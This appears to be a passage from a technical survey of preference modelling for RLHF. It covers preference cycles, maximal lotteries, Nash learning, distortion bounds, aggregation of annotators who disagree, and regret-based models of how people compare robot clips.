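$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{ik}-r_{jk})}}\right].$$

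Here $r_{ik}$ is the score of item $i$ in ranking $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the share of answers that are coin flips. With one ranking and no coin flips, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

The researchers checked whether the extra parameters were just fitting noise by holding back a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting them from the rest. The mixture did at least as well as single-ranking models in most cases, with the largest gains on half-lives and driverless-car dilemmas. It helped little or not at all on jokes and populations.

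When a mixture of several rankings fits a model's judgements, the rankings don't always reflect different sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest American city, third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. The cause seems to be confusion about Denver in particular, since 13.8% of triples that included the city violated strong transitivity, compared with 5.7% overall. A mixture describes this confusion well, but nobody would want to preserve the confusion.

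The number of rankings is also uncertain. The method found an effective number of 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1's answers to the driverless-car dilemmas, but the researchers had capped the number at five, and the method became less reliable at five on artificial data. They also acknowledge that errors affecting several comparisons at once could be mistaken for extra rankings.

### Cycles in people's votes

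The same method found three rankings in human answers to the driverless-car dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a large public survey. The main ranking, with a weight of 59%, favoured sparing children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, favoured sparing law-abiding and high-status people such as doctors and executives. The third, with 15%, had no clear connection with the main one. Because the votes are pooled, they don't show whether 26% of people protect high-status victims or many people do so some of the time.

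*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) examines seven sets of human votes on AI models, five from Arena and two from another public collection. Four violated weak transitivity, but even those four had an overall winner, a model that beat each of the others in direct votes.

The winners are better established than the cycles. In Arena's votes on image generators, the top model won between 60% and 74% of votes against every rival. Three models below it formed a cycle, with majorities of 52%, 52% and 51%. It takes about 10,000 votes to put a 51% majority two standard errors from an even split. Gharat and colleagues counted the cycles without testing whether chance could explain them. They also found cycles in two sets of votes outside their main experiments, on video generators and text chatbots, where they required only one vote on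 each pair of models.

Arena's cycles would be hard to interpret even if they were well established. Each vote concerns a different prompt, so differences between prompts can produce cycles, as differences between voters do in Condorcet's paradox. One chatbot may beat another on mathematics prompts and lose to a third on poetry prompts, even if every visitor has the same consistent tastes.

Very little of this is directly about individual annotators of AI responses. Testing whether an annotator's preferences cycle would require that person to judge every pair among at least three responses, preferably more than once. MultiPref has only two responses per prompt. HelpSteer2 derives its preferences from ratings, and one person's ratings can't produce a cycle. Most of the human data that Jahan and colleagues collected come from vote totals on Reddit and Stack Exchange comments, which can't produce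 one either. We can't tell from such data whether annotators' own preferences cycle.

### How likely a cycle is in theory

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, argue that reward models are bound to fail because cycles are almost certain. Their theorem concerns $m\ge3$ people who each have a strict, consistent ranking of $n$ responses. In the simplest version, each person's ranking is a random draw in which all orders are equally likely. In a more general version, each response has a weight, and each person fills first place by a draw in which heavier responses are likelier, then second place from those left, and so on. The people draw independently, and the weights must stay between two fixed positive limits. Then

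$$P(\text{at least one cycle})\ \ge\ 1-c_1e^{-c_2n},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. In the general version they depend on the number of people and the limits on the weights.

This result comes from the number of triples. If three people rank three responses at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or 5.6%, produce a majority cycle. But 20 responses contain 1,140 triples, and on average 63 of them would be cyclic.

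The theorem is less damaging to reward models than it sounds. In the general version, the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers response $i$ to $j$ is exactly

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the weight of response $i$. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the whole population's preferences fit a single set of scores and contain no cycle. The cycles appear because a small panel votes, and another panel would produce different ones. If the developer wants to represent those particular people, the cycles are real. If the panel is a sample from a wider public, scores describe that public perfectly and the cycles are sampling error.

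A cycle also doesn't rule out an overall winner. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them. Under their assumptions, the chance of such a winner falls as responses are added, but much more slowly than the chance of avoiding every cycle. With three people and three responses, a winner exists 94% of the time. With three people and $n$ responses, the chance of a winner falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves it.

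### What different methods do with one cycle

In the example, A beats B with 60% of the votes, B beats C with 80%, and C beats A with 70%, so there is a cycle and no option beats both of the others. If each pair has equally many votes, the Bradley–Terry scores are 0.41 for B and 0 for both A and C. The Borda scores give the same ranking, with 0.60 for B and 0.45 for both A and C. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that B beats A with 60% of the votes, but A actually got 60%.

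A general preference model can represent any cycle because it predicts each pair directly. It is usually a neural network that reads the prompt and both responses and outputs the probability that people prefer one to the other. It takes more work to use than a reward model, which can score 64 candidate responses in 64 runs. Comparing every pair takes 2,016 runs, and choosing one response still requires a rule for combining the results.

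Giving each response two numbers instead of one is cheaper. If response $i$ has the numbers $a_i$ and $b_i$, one can set

$$\ln\frac{P(i\text{ beats }j)}{P(j\text{ beats }i)}=a_ib_j-b_ia_j.$$

With $(1,\,0)$ for A, $(0,\,0.41)$ for B and $(-3.42,\,-0.85)$ for C, this reproduces all three votes. The network then needs to process each response only once. But two numbers per response can fit any three votes, including accidental ones.

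A maximal lottery provides a rule for choosing. It is a random mixture of responses that no other response or mixture beats on average. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margins over an even split are 10 points for A over B, 30 for B over C and 20 for C over A, so the lottery gives A a probability of 1/2, B 1/3 and C 1/6. Against A, for example, it wins

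$$\tfrac12(0.5)+\tfrac13(0.4)+\tfrac16(0.7)=0.5,$$

and it gets 50% against B and C as well. A is the most likely choice, although the Bradley–Terry model puts it joint last.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, aims for such a lottery over everything a language model can write. Two policies play a game in which each tries to produce the response that a general preference model prefers:

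$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\text{ is preferred to }\pi').$$

Training each policy to beat the other's latest version can go round in circles. If the first policy always writes B, the second learns to write A, the first switches to C, and the second then switches to B, which restarts the cycle. If each policy is instead trained against the average of everything the other has written so far, the long-run shares of A, B and C approach the lottery. In practice, training also penalises distance from the starting model. Each step needs a rival response and a judgement comparing it with the policy's own, neither of which ordinary RLHF requires.

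Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or penalties, the solution to this game is a single response exactly when there is an overall winner, and that response is the winner. Otherwise, the policy mixes at least three responses. They see this mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, whereas RLHF, when fully optimized, always gives the response with the highest score.

In the example, that advantage is doubtful. The closest fit by a mixture of consistent people has 33% who rank the responses A, B, C, 43% who rank them B, C, A, and 23% who rank them C, A, B. It misses each vote share by about three percentage points, since no such mixture can fit them exactly. If these groups are real, the methods compare as follows:

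| Method | What people receive | Lowest vote share against A, B or C | People who get their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, pushed to its limit | B | 40% | 43% |
| Maximal lottery | A half the time, B a third, C a sixth | 50% | 35% |
| Mixture, with each person's group known | Their own first choice | 78% | 100% |

The first two rows use the actual vote shares, and the last uses the fitted groups. The lottery gives everyone some chance of getting their favourite, but the response doesn't depend on who is asking, and fewer people get their favourite than if the chatbot always answered B. The mixture does far better, but only if the developer can tell which group a person belongs to, which takes several answers from each person.

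RLHF also doesn't have to collapse to one response. If the starting model is equally likely to write each of the three responses, the formula for the best policy with $\beta=1$ gives B 43% of the time and A and C 29% each. With $\beta=5$, B's share rises to 79%. A developer who wants variety can get some by using a smaller $\beta$, though the shares won't match the lottery's.

### When one score is enough

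A single score for each response is still a reasonable default for most reward models. It takes little compute, works directly with reinforcement learning, and is less able to fit noise in the data. Most of the cycles in human votes on AI models are untested or too weak to confirm. The stronger evidence for violations of transitivity comes from AI judges, which have a position bias that a developer would want to remove. A general preference model trained on a judge that favours the first response may learn the resulting cycles as if they were preferences, and a lottery would then randomise among the responses in those cycles.

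Ranking responses by a single score can still miss an overall winner, as in the earlier example with a near-copy, where a maximal lottery would always have chosen the winner. If the chatbot's response will compete against typical alternatives, the highest-scoring one wins more often, but a developer who wants one response that no alternative beats should choose the overall winner.

The cheapest way to guard against this is to use the scores to make a shortlist and then collect direct votes among the top few. Four responses form six pairs, so 250 votes on each pair would cost $1,500 at a dollar per vote. That is too much for every prompt but affordable for a decision such as which version of a chatbot to release. If one candidate beats the rest, cycles among the others don't matter. If none does, the developer should check whether the cycle disappears when annotators see the responses in the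 other order or are allowed to declare a tie. If the cycle remains, the developer should collect all three comparisons from the same people. A mixture is worth fitting if each person's answers are consistent, but if individuals' own answers cycle, they need questions that separate the features they are weighing.

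## Combining the judgements of people who want different things

Suppose 100 people choose between two responses, A and B, and all of them answer truthfully, without guessing or making mistakes. A is worth 1 more than B to each of sixty people, and B is worth 4 more than A to each of the other forty. A wins the vote by 60 to 40, but choosing A produces a total gain of 60 and choosing B a total gain of 160, so B is better on average. More votes of the same kind would only make A's lead more certain.

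Comparing totals assumes that one person's gain of 4 counts as much as four other people's gains of 1. Neither choices between responses nor stated amounts of money can show whether this is right. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's amounts by how widely those amounts varied. If the forty feel four times as strongly as the sixty about everything, that division removes the difference in strength and A wins again. If they feel strongly only about this pair, most of the difference remains.

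### Why votes don't reveal average value

Real people waver, and they waver more when they care less. The votes can therefore carry some information about strength, depending on how the chance of choosing a response rises with its value:

| How people choose | The sixty choose A | The forty choose B | A's share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the response they prefer | 100% | 100% | 60% |
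| By the Bradley–Terry formula | 73% | 98% | 45% |
| 50% plus 10 points per unit of gain | 60% | 90% | 40% |

In the last row, the link between value and choice is linear, so A's share is 50% plus ten percentage points for each unit of its average lead. A share of 40% therefore means that A trails by 1 on average, which is correct. This works for any distribution of gains, because averaging people's chances of choosing A is equivalent to averaging their gains.

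The Bradley–Terry curve flattens as it approaches 100%, so a gain of 4 moves someone's chance of choosing B only about twice as far from 50% as a gain of 1 does. B still wins the vote, but a model fitted to the pooled votes estimates B's lead at 0.22 when the true average is 1.

With other numbers, you can't even tell from the votes which response is better. If 32% of people gain 4 from B and 68% gain 1 from A, the vote is almost even, but B is better by 0.6 on average. If A and B are swapped, the vote is still almost even, but A is better by 0.6. Halpern and colleagues explain that such pairs of populations exist for every link that isn't linear, even with one prompt and two responses. A linear link can't hold for gains of every size. If each unit of gain added ten percentage points to the chance that someone picks a response, a gain of 6 would raise that chance from 50% to 110%.

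### How much value training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss by "distortion". They divide the average value of the best possible policy by the average value of the policy that training produces, and take the worst case over all populations. If everyone in the opening example gets nothing from the response they like less, A is worth 0.6 on average and B 1.6, so a method that picks A has a ratio of 2.7. (The ratio depends on where zero lies. If both responses were worth another 10 to everybody, it would be only 1.09.)

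Gölz and colleagues assume that each response is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and that a person chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(b(u(x)-u(y)))$. Here $u$ is the value to that person, and $b$, which is the same for everyone, measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

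$$D(b)=\frac b2\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}.$$

If people pick the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time, $b$ is about 4.6 and $D(b)$ about 2.34.

To see where the loss comes from, suppose 19% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 81% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. With $b=4.6$, people's choices split almost exactly 50 to 50 on every pair, so no method can find the special response except by luck, even though its average value is 0.19 and that of each other response is 0.08.

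| Setting | Nash learning | RLHF and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| The policy can move freely | $D(b)$, or 2.34 | More than $D(b)$, at most $D(b)^2$, or 5.5 |
| The policy must stay near the starting model | $D(b)$, or 2.34 | Can grow exponentially with $b$ |
| The two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently | $D(b)$, or 2.34 | No limit |

Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average, therefore has the best guarantee available. RLHF can do much worse when the comparisons concern responses that the chatbot hardly ever writes. Suppose that 96% of people value response R at 1, P at 0.22 and Q at 0, while 4% value Q at 1 and the others at 0. Nearly all the comparisons are with R, but the starting model almost never writes R, and the limit on how far training can move the model prevents it from learning to. Q beats R in 4.9% of votes and P beats R in 4.6%, so the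 reward model scores Q above P. Training then pushes the chatbot towards Q, even though P would win 70% of direct votes against Q and is worth about five times as much on average.

Developers risk this mismatch when they reuse comparisons of other models' responses, and mostly avoid it when they compare the chatbot's own. Gölz and colleagues leave open how much RLHF can lose when the compared responses come from the starting model. Their analysis also treats each prompt separately and lets the policy take any form, so it leaves out errors in how a reward model generalises.

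### Measured losses

A worst-case bound gives the loss for the population that would make it largest, and a chatbot's users may be nothing like that population. The measured losses are much smaller, but they come from only a few small experiments.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as the true values. They generated one comparison per person, trained policies on these comparisons, and tested them on the ratings of people left out of the training. They measured results for six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age or coffee expertise. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.28, meaning that the best single policy for that group would have given it 28% more value. When coffees were served at random, the worst-served group's distortion was 1.12.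 Nash learning beat random serving for the population as a whole but did worse for several groups.

The simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, which makes $b$ infinite. The theory gives no guarantee in that case, but the measured loss was modest. In a similar test, a language model played people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?". The worst group's distortion under Nash learning was 1.36. Brodkey and colleagues had picked some of the groups for having tastes that differed from the average. They didn't test RLHF.

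In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues studied a setting closer to ordinary chatbot training. They simulated three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and labelled each pair according to a randomly chosen type. A reward model trained on these labels with Llama-3-8B, a 2024 language model, agreed with the average of the three types on 89.6% of test pairs. A training method that accounted for the types raised this to 93.9%. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. Ignoring the differences between types therefore lowered agreement by about four percentage points in both cases, although preferences about length are simpler than most.

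They also estimated values from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 20% of the questions, the Borda ranking of the answers could change if some answers appeared in comparisons more often than others, and for 9% the top answer could change. The average value of an answer doesn't depend on how often it appears.

Borda scores can also favour compromise. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of people value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third have the opposite tastes, and the rest value a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones, but the medium summary wins 50.3% of votes against either, so it ranks first. Halpern and colleagues write that this can be seen either as finding the response that no group strongly objects to or as rewarding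 blandness.

### What majority labels discard

Many developers replace several annotators' answers with the majority label before training. With enough votes on every pair, this produces the Copeland ranking described earlier. If A beats both B and C with 52% of the votes, and B beats C with 90%, Copeland ranks A first because it beats both rivals. Borda ranks B first because its average vote share is 69%, compared with 52% for A.

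Most data sets have only a few labels per pair, so majority voting only partly removes the minority's preference. If 60% of people prefer A, a majority of three annotators prefers A 65% of the time, and the fitted gap between A and B grows by half, from 0.41 to 0.61. With 101 annotators per pair, A would win about 98% of the majority votes, and the minority's preference would almost vanish from the data. Training on the individual answers avoids this and requires no extra labels.

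### When everyone prefers the response that scores lower

A reward model can contradict a unanimous preference. In the earlier example, the model scored responses only by length, and no such score could have ranked them correctly. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can make the same error even when some set of weights would rank the responses correctly.

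Take two features, warmth and detail. Sixty per cent of annotators value a unit of warmth at 2 and a unit of detail at −1, and 40% value warmth at −1 and detail at 2. They compare every pair among four responses, always choosing the one worth more to them:

| Response | Warmth | Detail | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0.34 |
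| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain, revised | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.07 | −0.003 |
| Detailed | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −0.26 |

Everyone prefers the revised response to the plain one, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the revised one lower. Weights of 2 and −1 would have matched the majority on all six pairs.

The cause is again that votes don't record how strongly annotators prefer a response. Most annotators dislike detail, so its weight comes out negative, although those who like detail care twice as much. The unanimous pair can't correct this because the two responses are nearly identical, so changing the weights hardly changes the gap between their scores. The general proof, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises, also uses two responses that differ by a vanishingly small amount. It covers a wide class of loss functions, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

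The mistake does almost no harm in this example, because even with $\beta=5$, training would shift the odds between the two responses by only about 1%. Larger differences can do more damage, as the example about length showed. Real reward models also adjust their features as well as the weights. According to Halpern and colleagues, *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that richer kinds of reward model can fail in the same way. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) partly fixes the problem for weighted sums with an algorithm that contradicts unanimous preferences and majority rankings less often than the Bradley–Terry fit does.

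### What richer data would reveal

An even vote can mean that nobody cares or that two halves of the population feel strongly in opposite directions. Asking each person about two similar pairs, instead of one, can distinguish these cases. A person's two answers match about half the time if nobody cares, and nearly always if the population is split. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that two comparisons per person can reveal the whole distribution of tastes if each person's values depend on known features in a simple way.

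Shirali and colleagues use such linked answers to correct DPO. If $m$ is B's average lead over A and $V$ is how much that lead varies between people, then

$$P(\text{B is chosen})\approx\sigma(m)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(m)\,V,$$

where $\sigma''$ measures how sharply the Bradley–Terry curve bends. Ordinary DPO ignores the last term. Pooled votes can't reveal $V$, but pairs of answers from the same people can provide an estimate. In the opening example, the correction raises B's estimated lead from 0.22 to about 0.45. That is still less than half the true lead, because the formula works best when people differ only a little. In a small simulation, Shirali and colleagues got closer to the best policy by making the correction stronger than the theory recommends.

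An exact method needs a panel that represents every type of person. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a person's odds of choosing B over A are $e^{g}$, where $g$ is how much more B is worth to them. For a panel with three of the sixty and two of the forty, the odds that all five choose B rather than all choosing A are

$$e^{4+4-1-1-1}=e^{5}.$$

Dividing the exponent by five gives an average lead of exactly 1. But the five agree in only 1.9% of cases, and the method discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, every loss function of this kind that finds the best policy must discard the disagreements. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the models' scores, and using the averages to relabel the data.

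Asking someone to pick the best of three responses also links comparisons from the same person, since choosing A means preferring it to both B and C. Halpern and colleagues report that this can identify people's tastes almost completely under suitable conditions. They also mention response times, because a quick choice may indicate a strong preference. With chatbot responses, the developer would first have to allow for reading time, which could easily hide any hesitation over the choice.

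The easiest improvement is to record who gave each answer. A data company that pays annotators already has this information, and the developer can use it to link each person's answers without asking any new questions. Some published data sets, including HelpSteer2, omit it.

### What to do with the disagreement

Even a developer who knew everyone's values would have to decide what to do with them. In the opening example, again with nothing gained from the less-preferred response, the main options come out like this:

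| Policy | Average gain | People who get their favourite |
|---|---|---|
| The majority's choice, A | 0.6 | 60% |
| The highest average, B | 1.6 | 40% |
| A 60% of the time and B 40% | 1.0 | 52% |
| Each person's own favourite | 2.2 | 100% |

Shirali and colleagues defend the average as the target for a single model because comparisons don't determine the absolute level of anyone's scores. Suppose one person gives A 2 and B 1, and another gives A 0 and B 3. A rule that protects whoever is worst off picks B, because B's lowest score is 1 and A's is 0. If we add 10 to both of the second person's scores, their choices stay the same but the rule now picks A. The average favours B by the same amount either way. However, an average can leave a minority badly off, or even a majority, as it does with the sixty here. Protecting the worst off requires a zero point that means the same for everyone,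 which comparisons can't provide. Shirali and colleagues accept that policymakers may want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. This can show the developer that a response is contested before training makes the chatbot more or less likely to produce it. But the developer still has to decide how to handle contested responses, and when answers are anonymous, the model can't reliably distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency in one person's answers.

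Personalised rewards produce the largest gain in the table, because nobody has to compromise. In the coffee experiment, a policy that took account of each person's groups reduced the worst group's distortion from 1.28 to 1.08. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect, with accuracy rising from 46.9% for a single reward model to 67.9% for separate models of three clusters of simulated annotators. However, the single model did worse than chance, so it was a weak baseline. The three groups also had 20 annotators each, so the experiment provides little evidence about majorities outvoting minorities.

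Personalisation requires data about each user, and most users provide little. Developers can manage with less data per user by learning a few reward components shared by all users, then estimating only how much each component matters to each user. Halpern and colleagues also warn that a chatbot fitted to each user may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

Proportional representation preserves minority views without requiring the chatbot to identify the user. In 2025, Halpern and three of the same colleagues proposed a version that trains a small set of reward models whose combined votes match the observed shares of human preferences. The chatbot can sample from the policies trained with these models, or show several responses and let the user choose. Sampling suits requests for stories or ideas, where repeat users benefit from variety, but for a medical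 question it would deliberately give some users worse advice.

The right choice therefore depends on the prompt. A user's preference for short poems affects nobody else, so there is little reason to overrule it. For factual accuracy and dangerous requests, Shirali and colleagues suggest that a widely accepted standard may matter more than individual preferences. A developer could use a single reward model for accuracy and safety and personalise only the style, provided that annotators judged style separately.

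## When the value of one part depends on the rest

Judging style separately from accuracy works only if the same style is best for accurate and inaccurate responses, and often it isn't. A confident tone makes a correct answer better and a wrong one more dangerous, so a rater can't judge the tone without knowing whether the answer is right.

Developers rely on separability in several places. When they train robots on short clips, they usually score each step and add up the scores. When they train chatbots, they may judge helpfulness, accuracy and tone separately and add the results. A panel deciding what a response should contain may vote on each element in turn.

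### Adding up the steps of a clip

The total reward for the steps of clip $A$ is its partial return, $R(A)$. In the usual model of how people compare clips, the chance that someone prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\big(R(A)-R(B)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the curve from the Bradley–Terry formula.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can fail with a robot that moves across a grid towards a goal and gets a reward of −1 for every step. Suppose two clips both start five squares from the goal and last two steps. In clip A the robot ends three squares from the goal, while in clip B it goes the wrong way and ends seven squares away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the formula predicts an even split, but most people would surely choose A.

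Knox and colleagues propose that people compare regret instead, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward that the robot can still earn from position $s$. If nothing depends on chance,

$$\text{regret}(A)=V^*(\text{start})-\big(R(A)+V^*(\text{end})\big),$$

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\big(\text{regret}(B)-\text{regret}(A)\big).$$

From five squares away, the best possible total is −5. Clip A scores −2 and ends with three steps to go, so its regret is $-5-(-2-3)=0$. Clip B also scores −2 but ends with seven steps to go, so its regret is 4. The formula predicts that people choose A about 98% of the time.

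The difference can matter for safety. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it by the end. In another, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the scrape reduces the reward within a clip, so the clip of the car heading for the wall has the higher partial return.

When outcomes depend on chance, regret compares the expected result of each action with that of the best action available. Buying a lottery ticket that wins has a high partial return, but it still counts as a mistake if the ticket cost more than its expected prize. Knox and colleagues suspect people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

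### What people chose in a delivery game

To test the two formulas, Knox and colleagues had people on Mechanical Turk compare three-step clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the total by a dollar or two. Participants learned these amounts by driving the van, and each then judged 40 to 50 pairs. After removing people who misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

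Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did. The average penalty for wrong predictions (the log loss) was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The probability each formula gave to the answer people chose was typically about 57% for regret and 54% for partial return, so even regret leaves a lot of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

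The researchers then learned rewards from the answers and trained the van on them. With about 180 or more answers, both formulas always led to nearly perfect driving. With between about 18 and 90 answers, regret did so more often than partial return. The researchers had chosen some of the pairs specifically to improve partial return's results. Without those pairs, the van trained with partial return drove worse than one that moved at random.

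Part of the problem is that, under partial return, comparing equally long clips can't reveal a constant added to the reward for every step. Adding 2 per step changes both totals by the same amount, so partial return predicts the same choices as before. But in the grid example, this raises the reward for each step from -1 to 1, and the robot does best by never reaching the goal. An added constant, harmless when a chatbot chose among responses to one prompt, can therefore ruin a task whose length the robot controls. Regret doesn't have this problem, because adding the constant changes which behaviour is best and therefore which clips have low regret.

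### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most developers still use the partial-return formula. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people actually answer by regret, the score this formula fits to a step estimates the step's advantage, which is how much worse the step is than the best one available. The best step has an advantage of 0, and worse steps have negative advantages.

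If the estimates were exact, the mistake would do no harm. A robot that adds up advantages gets the highest total by taking the best step each time, which is what the developer wanted. It would also learn faster than from the true rewards, because each score already accounts for what the step leads to.

Estimates have errors, though. If four steps around a block each score 0.1 when they should score 0 or less, every lap earns 0.4, and the robot can circle forever instead of finishing the delivery. If every loop has a negative total, the robot tries to end the task, even when it should carry on. Treating advantages as rewards changed performance in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted whether the change would help or hurt. Developers can reduce the problem by including clips that continue after the task has ended, with the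 reward fixed at zero from then on. Knox and colleagues think the standard method may work so well, despite describing people poorly, because the mistake is mild, but they warn against relying on it.

They also apply this to chatbots. Standard RLHF picks the response that scores best now and ignores the rest of the conversation. Ignoring later turns is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because rewards from those turns should count too, but it makes sense if the score is an advantage, because the annotator has already taken them into account. For example, an annotator may prefer a clarifying question to an immediate answer because it will lead to a better answer. A developer who added such scores over a whole conversation could run into the same problem as with the robot. If every clarifying question scored above zero, a chatbot could raise its total by asking them indefinitely.

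### Getting people to answer as the formula assumes

A developer can try to change how people answer instead of changing the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with versions of the delivery game. They showed people each clip's partial return or regret, taught them to calculate it, or changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to one that focused on outcomes or decisions.

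| Change | Intended basis for answers | Did answers move towards it? | Did the learned rewards improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the figures | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
| Display the figures | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, same game | Partial return | Yes | No, they got worse |
| Train people, same game | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Train people, then use a new game | Partial return | Yes | Yes |
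| Train people, then use a new game | Regret | No | Yes |
| Ask which path has "better immediate outcomes" | Partial return | Slightly | Yes |
| Ask which path "reflects better decision-making" | Regret | Not clearly | Yes |

Displaying the figures isn't practical because the developer would already need to know the rewards. The other rows come from groups of only nine or ten people, and the researchers judged the last column by looking at graphs. In the new game, learned rewards improved even though training hadn't moved people's answers towards regret, so something other than the intended change may have helped.

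In the third row, training made people's answers fit partial return more closely, but the rewards learned from them were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to information that the robot needs but partial-return answers can't contain, such as the constant described above.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to random places, asking people which path they would "prefer to start with" was meant to draw their attention to where the van ended up. It moved their answers significantly towards regret, which a different question was meant to do.

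In these experiments, the researchers set the rewards themselves, so they could check whether people were applying the same rewards in a different way. Annotators of chatbot responses bring their own values, so a developer who trains them to answer differently can't easily tell whether the training has also changed what they favour.

### People may not know the best behaviour

The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour when they see it. That is plausible for a robot two steps from a goal, but much less so for a robot with many joints or a chatbot in a long negotiation. Knox and colleagues acknowledge the problem and deliberately made the best route in the delivery game hard to work out.

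*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes a weaker assumption, that people judge a clip by adding the rewards in it to whatever they expect to follow, whether or not those expectations are right. For example, someone who wrongly believes that a road is closed will give a lower rating to a van that heads for it. The paper shows that, under this model, a developer can still infer the person's goals whatever the person believes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same formula to separate what people want for its own sake from what they value only because of what it leads to.

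In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) make a similar assumption to train a policy directly on comparisons of clips, without a reward model. They object that people can't estimate regret if they don't know the best behaviour. In their formula, people only need a rough idea of how well the current policy will do after the clip ends, which they can get from watching it.

This formula leaves out the value of the starting position, which can matter when the clips start in different places. Suppose one robot starts ten squares from the goal and moves two squares closer, while another starts three squares from the goal and moves two squares further away. If both then went straight to the goal, the first would have a total of $-2-8=-10$ and the second $-2-5=-7$. The formula therefore ranks the second robot higher, even though it moved away from the goal. Regret ranks the first robot higher, because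 its regret is 0 and the second robot's is 4.

Assmus and colleagues also work out how long a clip should be. If people watch $N$ steps in total, in clips of $L$ steps, the error in estimating the policy's value is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/\delta)}{N}}+\gamma^{L-1}\nu,$$

where $\nu$ is the largest error in people's forecasts and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Longer clips mean fewer comparisons, so making clips four times as long doubles the first term. But they also leave less to forecast. With $\gamma=0.99$, the forecasting error counts for 96% of its full size in a five-step clip and 61% in a fifty-step one. In a simulated running task, the best length increased with the number of steps watched, as the formula implies.

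No people took part in the experiments. In the robot experiments, a program used the assumed formula to generate 50 answers per pair, with the robot's actual later actions as the forecast. The results therefore support the algorithm, but not the assumption about how people judge.

The method also reduced toxic language in GPT-J, a small language model from 2021, by comparing single sentences instead of whole passages. On short passages it did about as well as a similar method that compared whole passages, and on longer ones it learned faster. Toxicity suits this approach because an insult is usually insulting regardless of the surrounding text, whereas a step in a proof may be useless or brilliant depending on the next step.

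### A response that nobody wanted

Suppose three annotators decide what a reply to the panicking user should contain. The options are a warm opening, a practice plan and a list of common mistakes. Each annotator wants exactly two of these:

| | Warm opening | Practice plan | List of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
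| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

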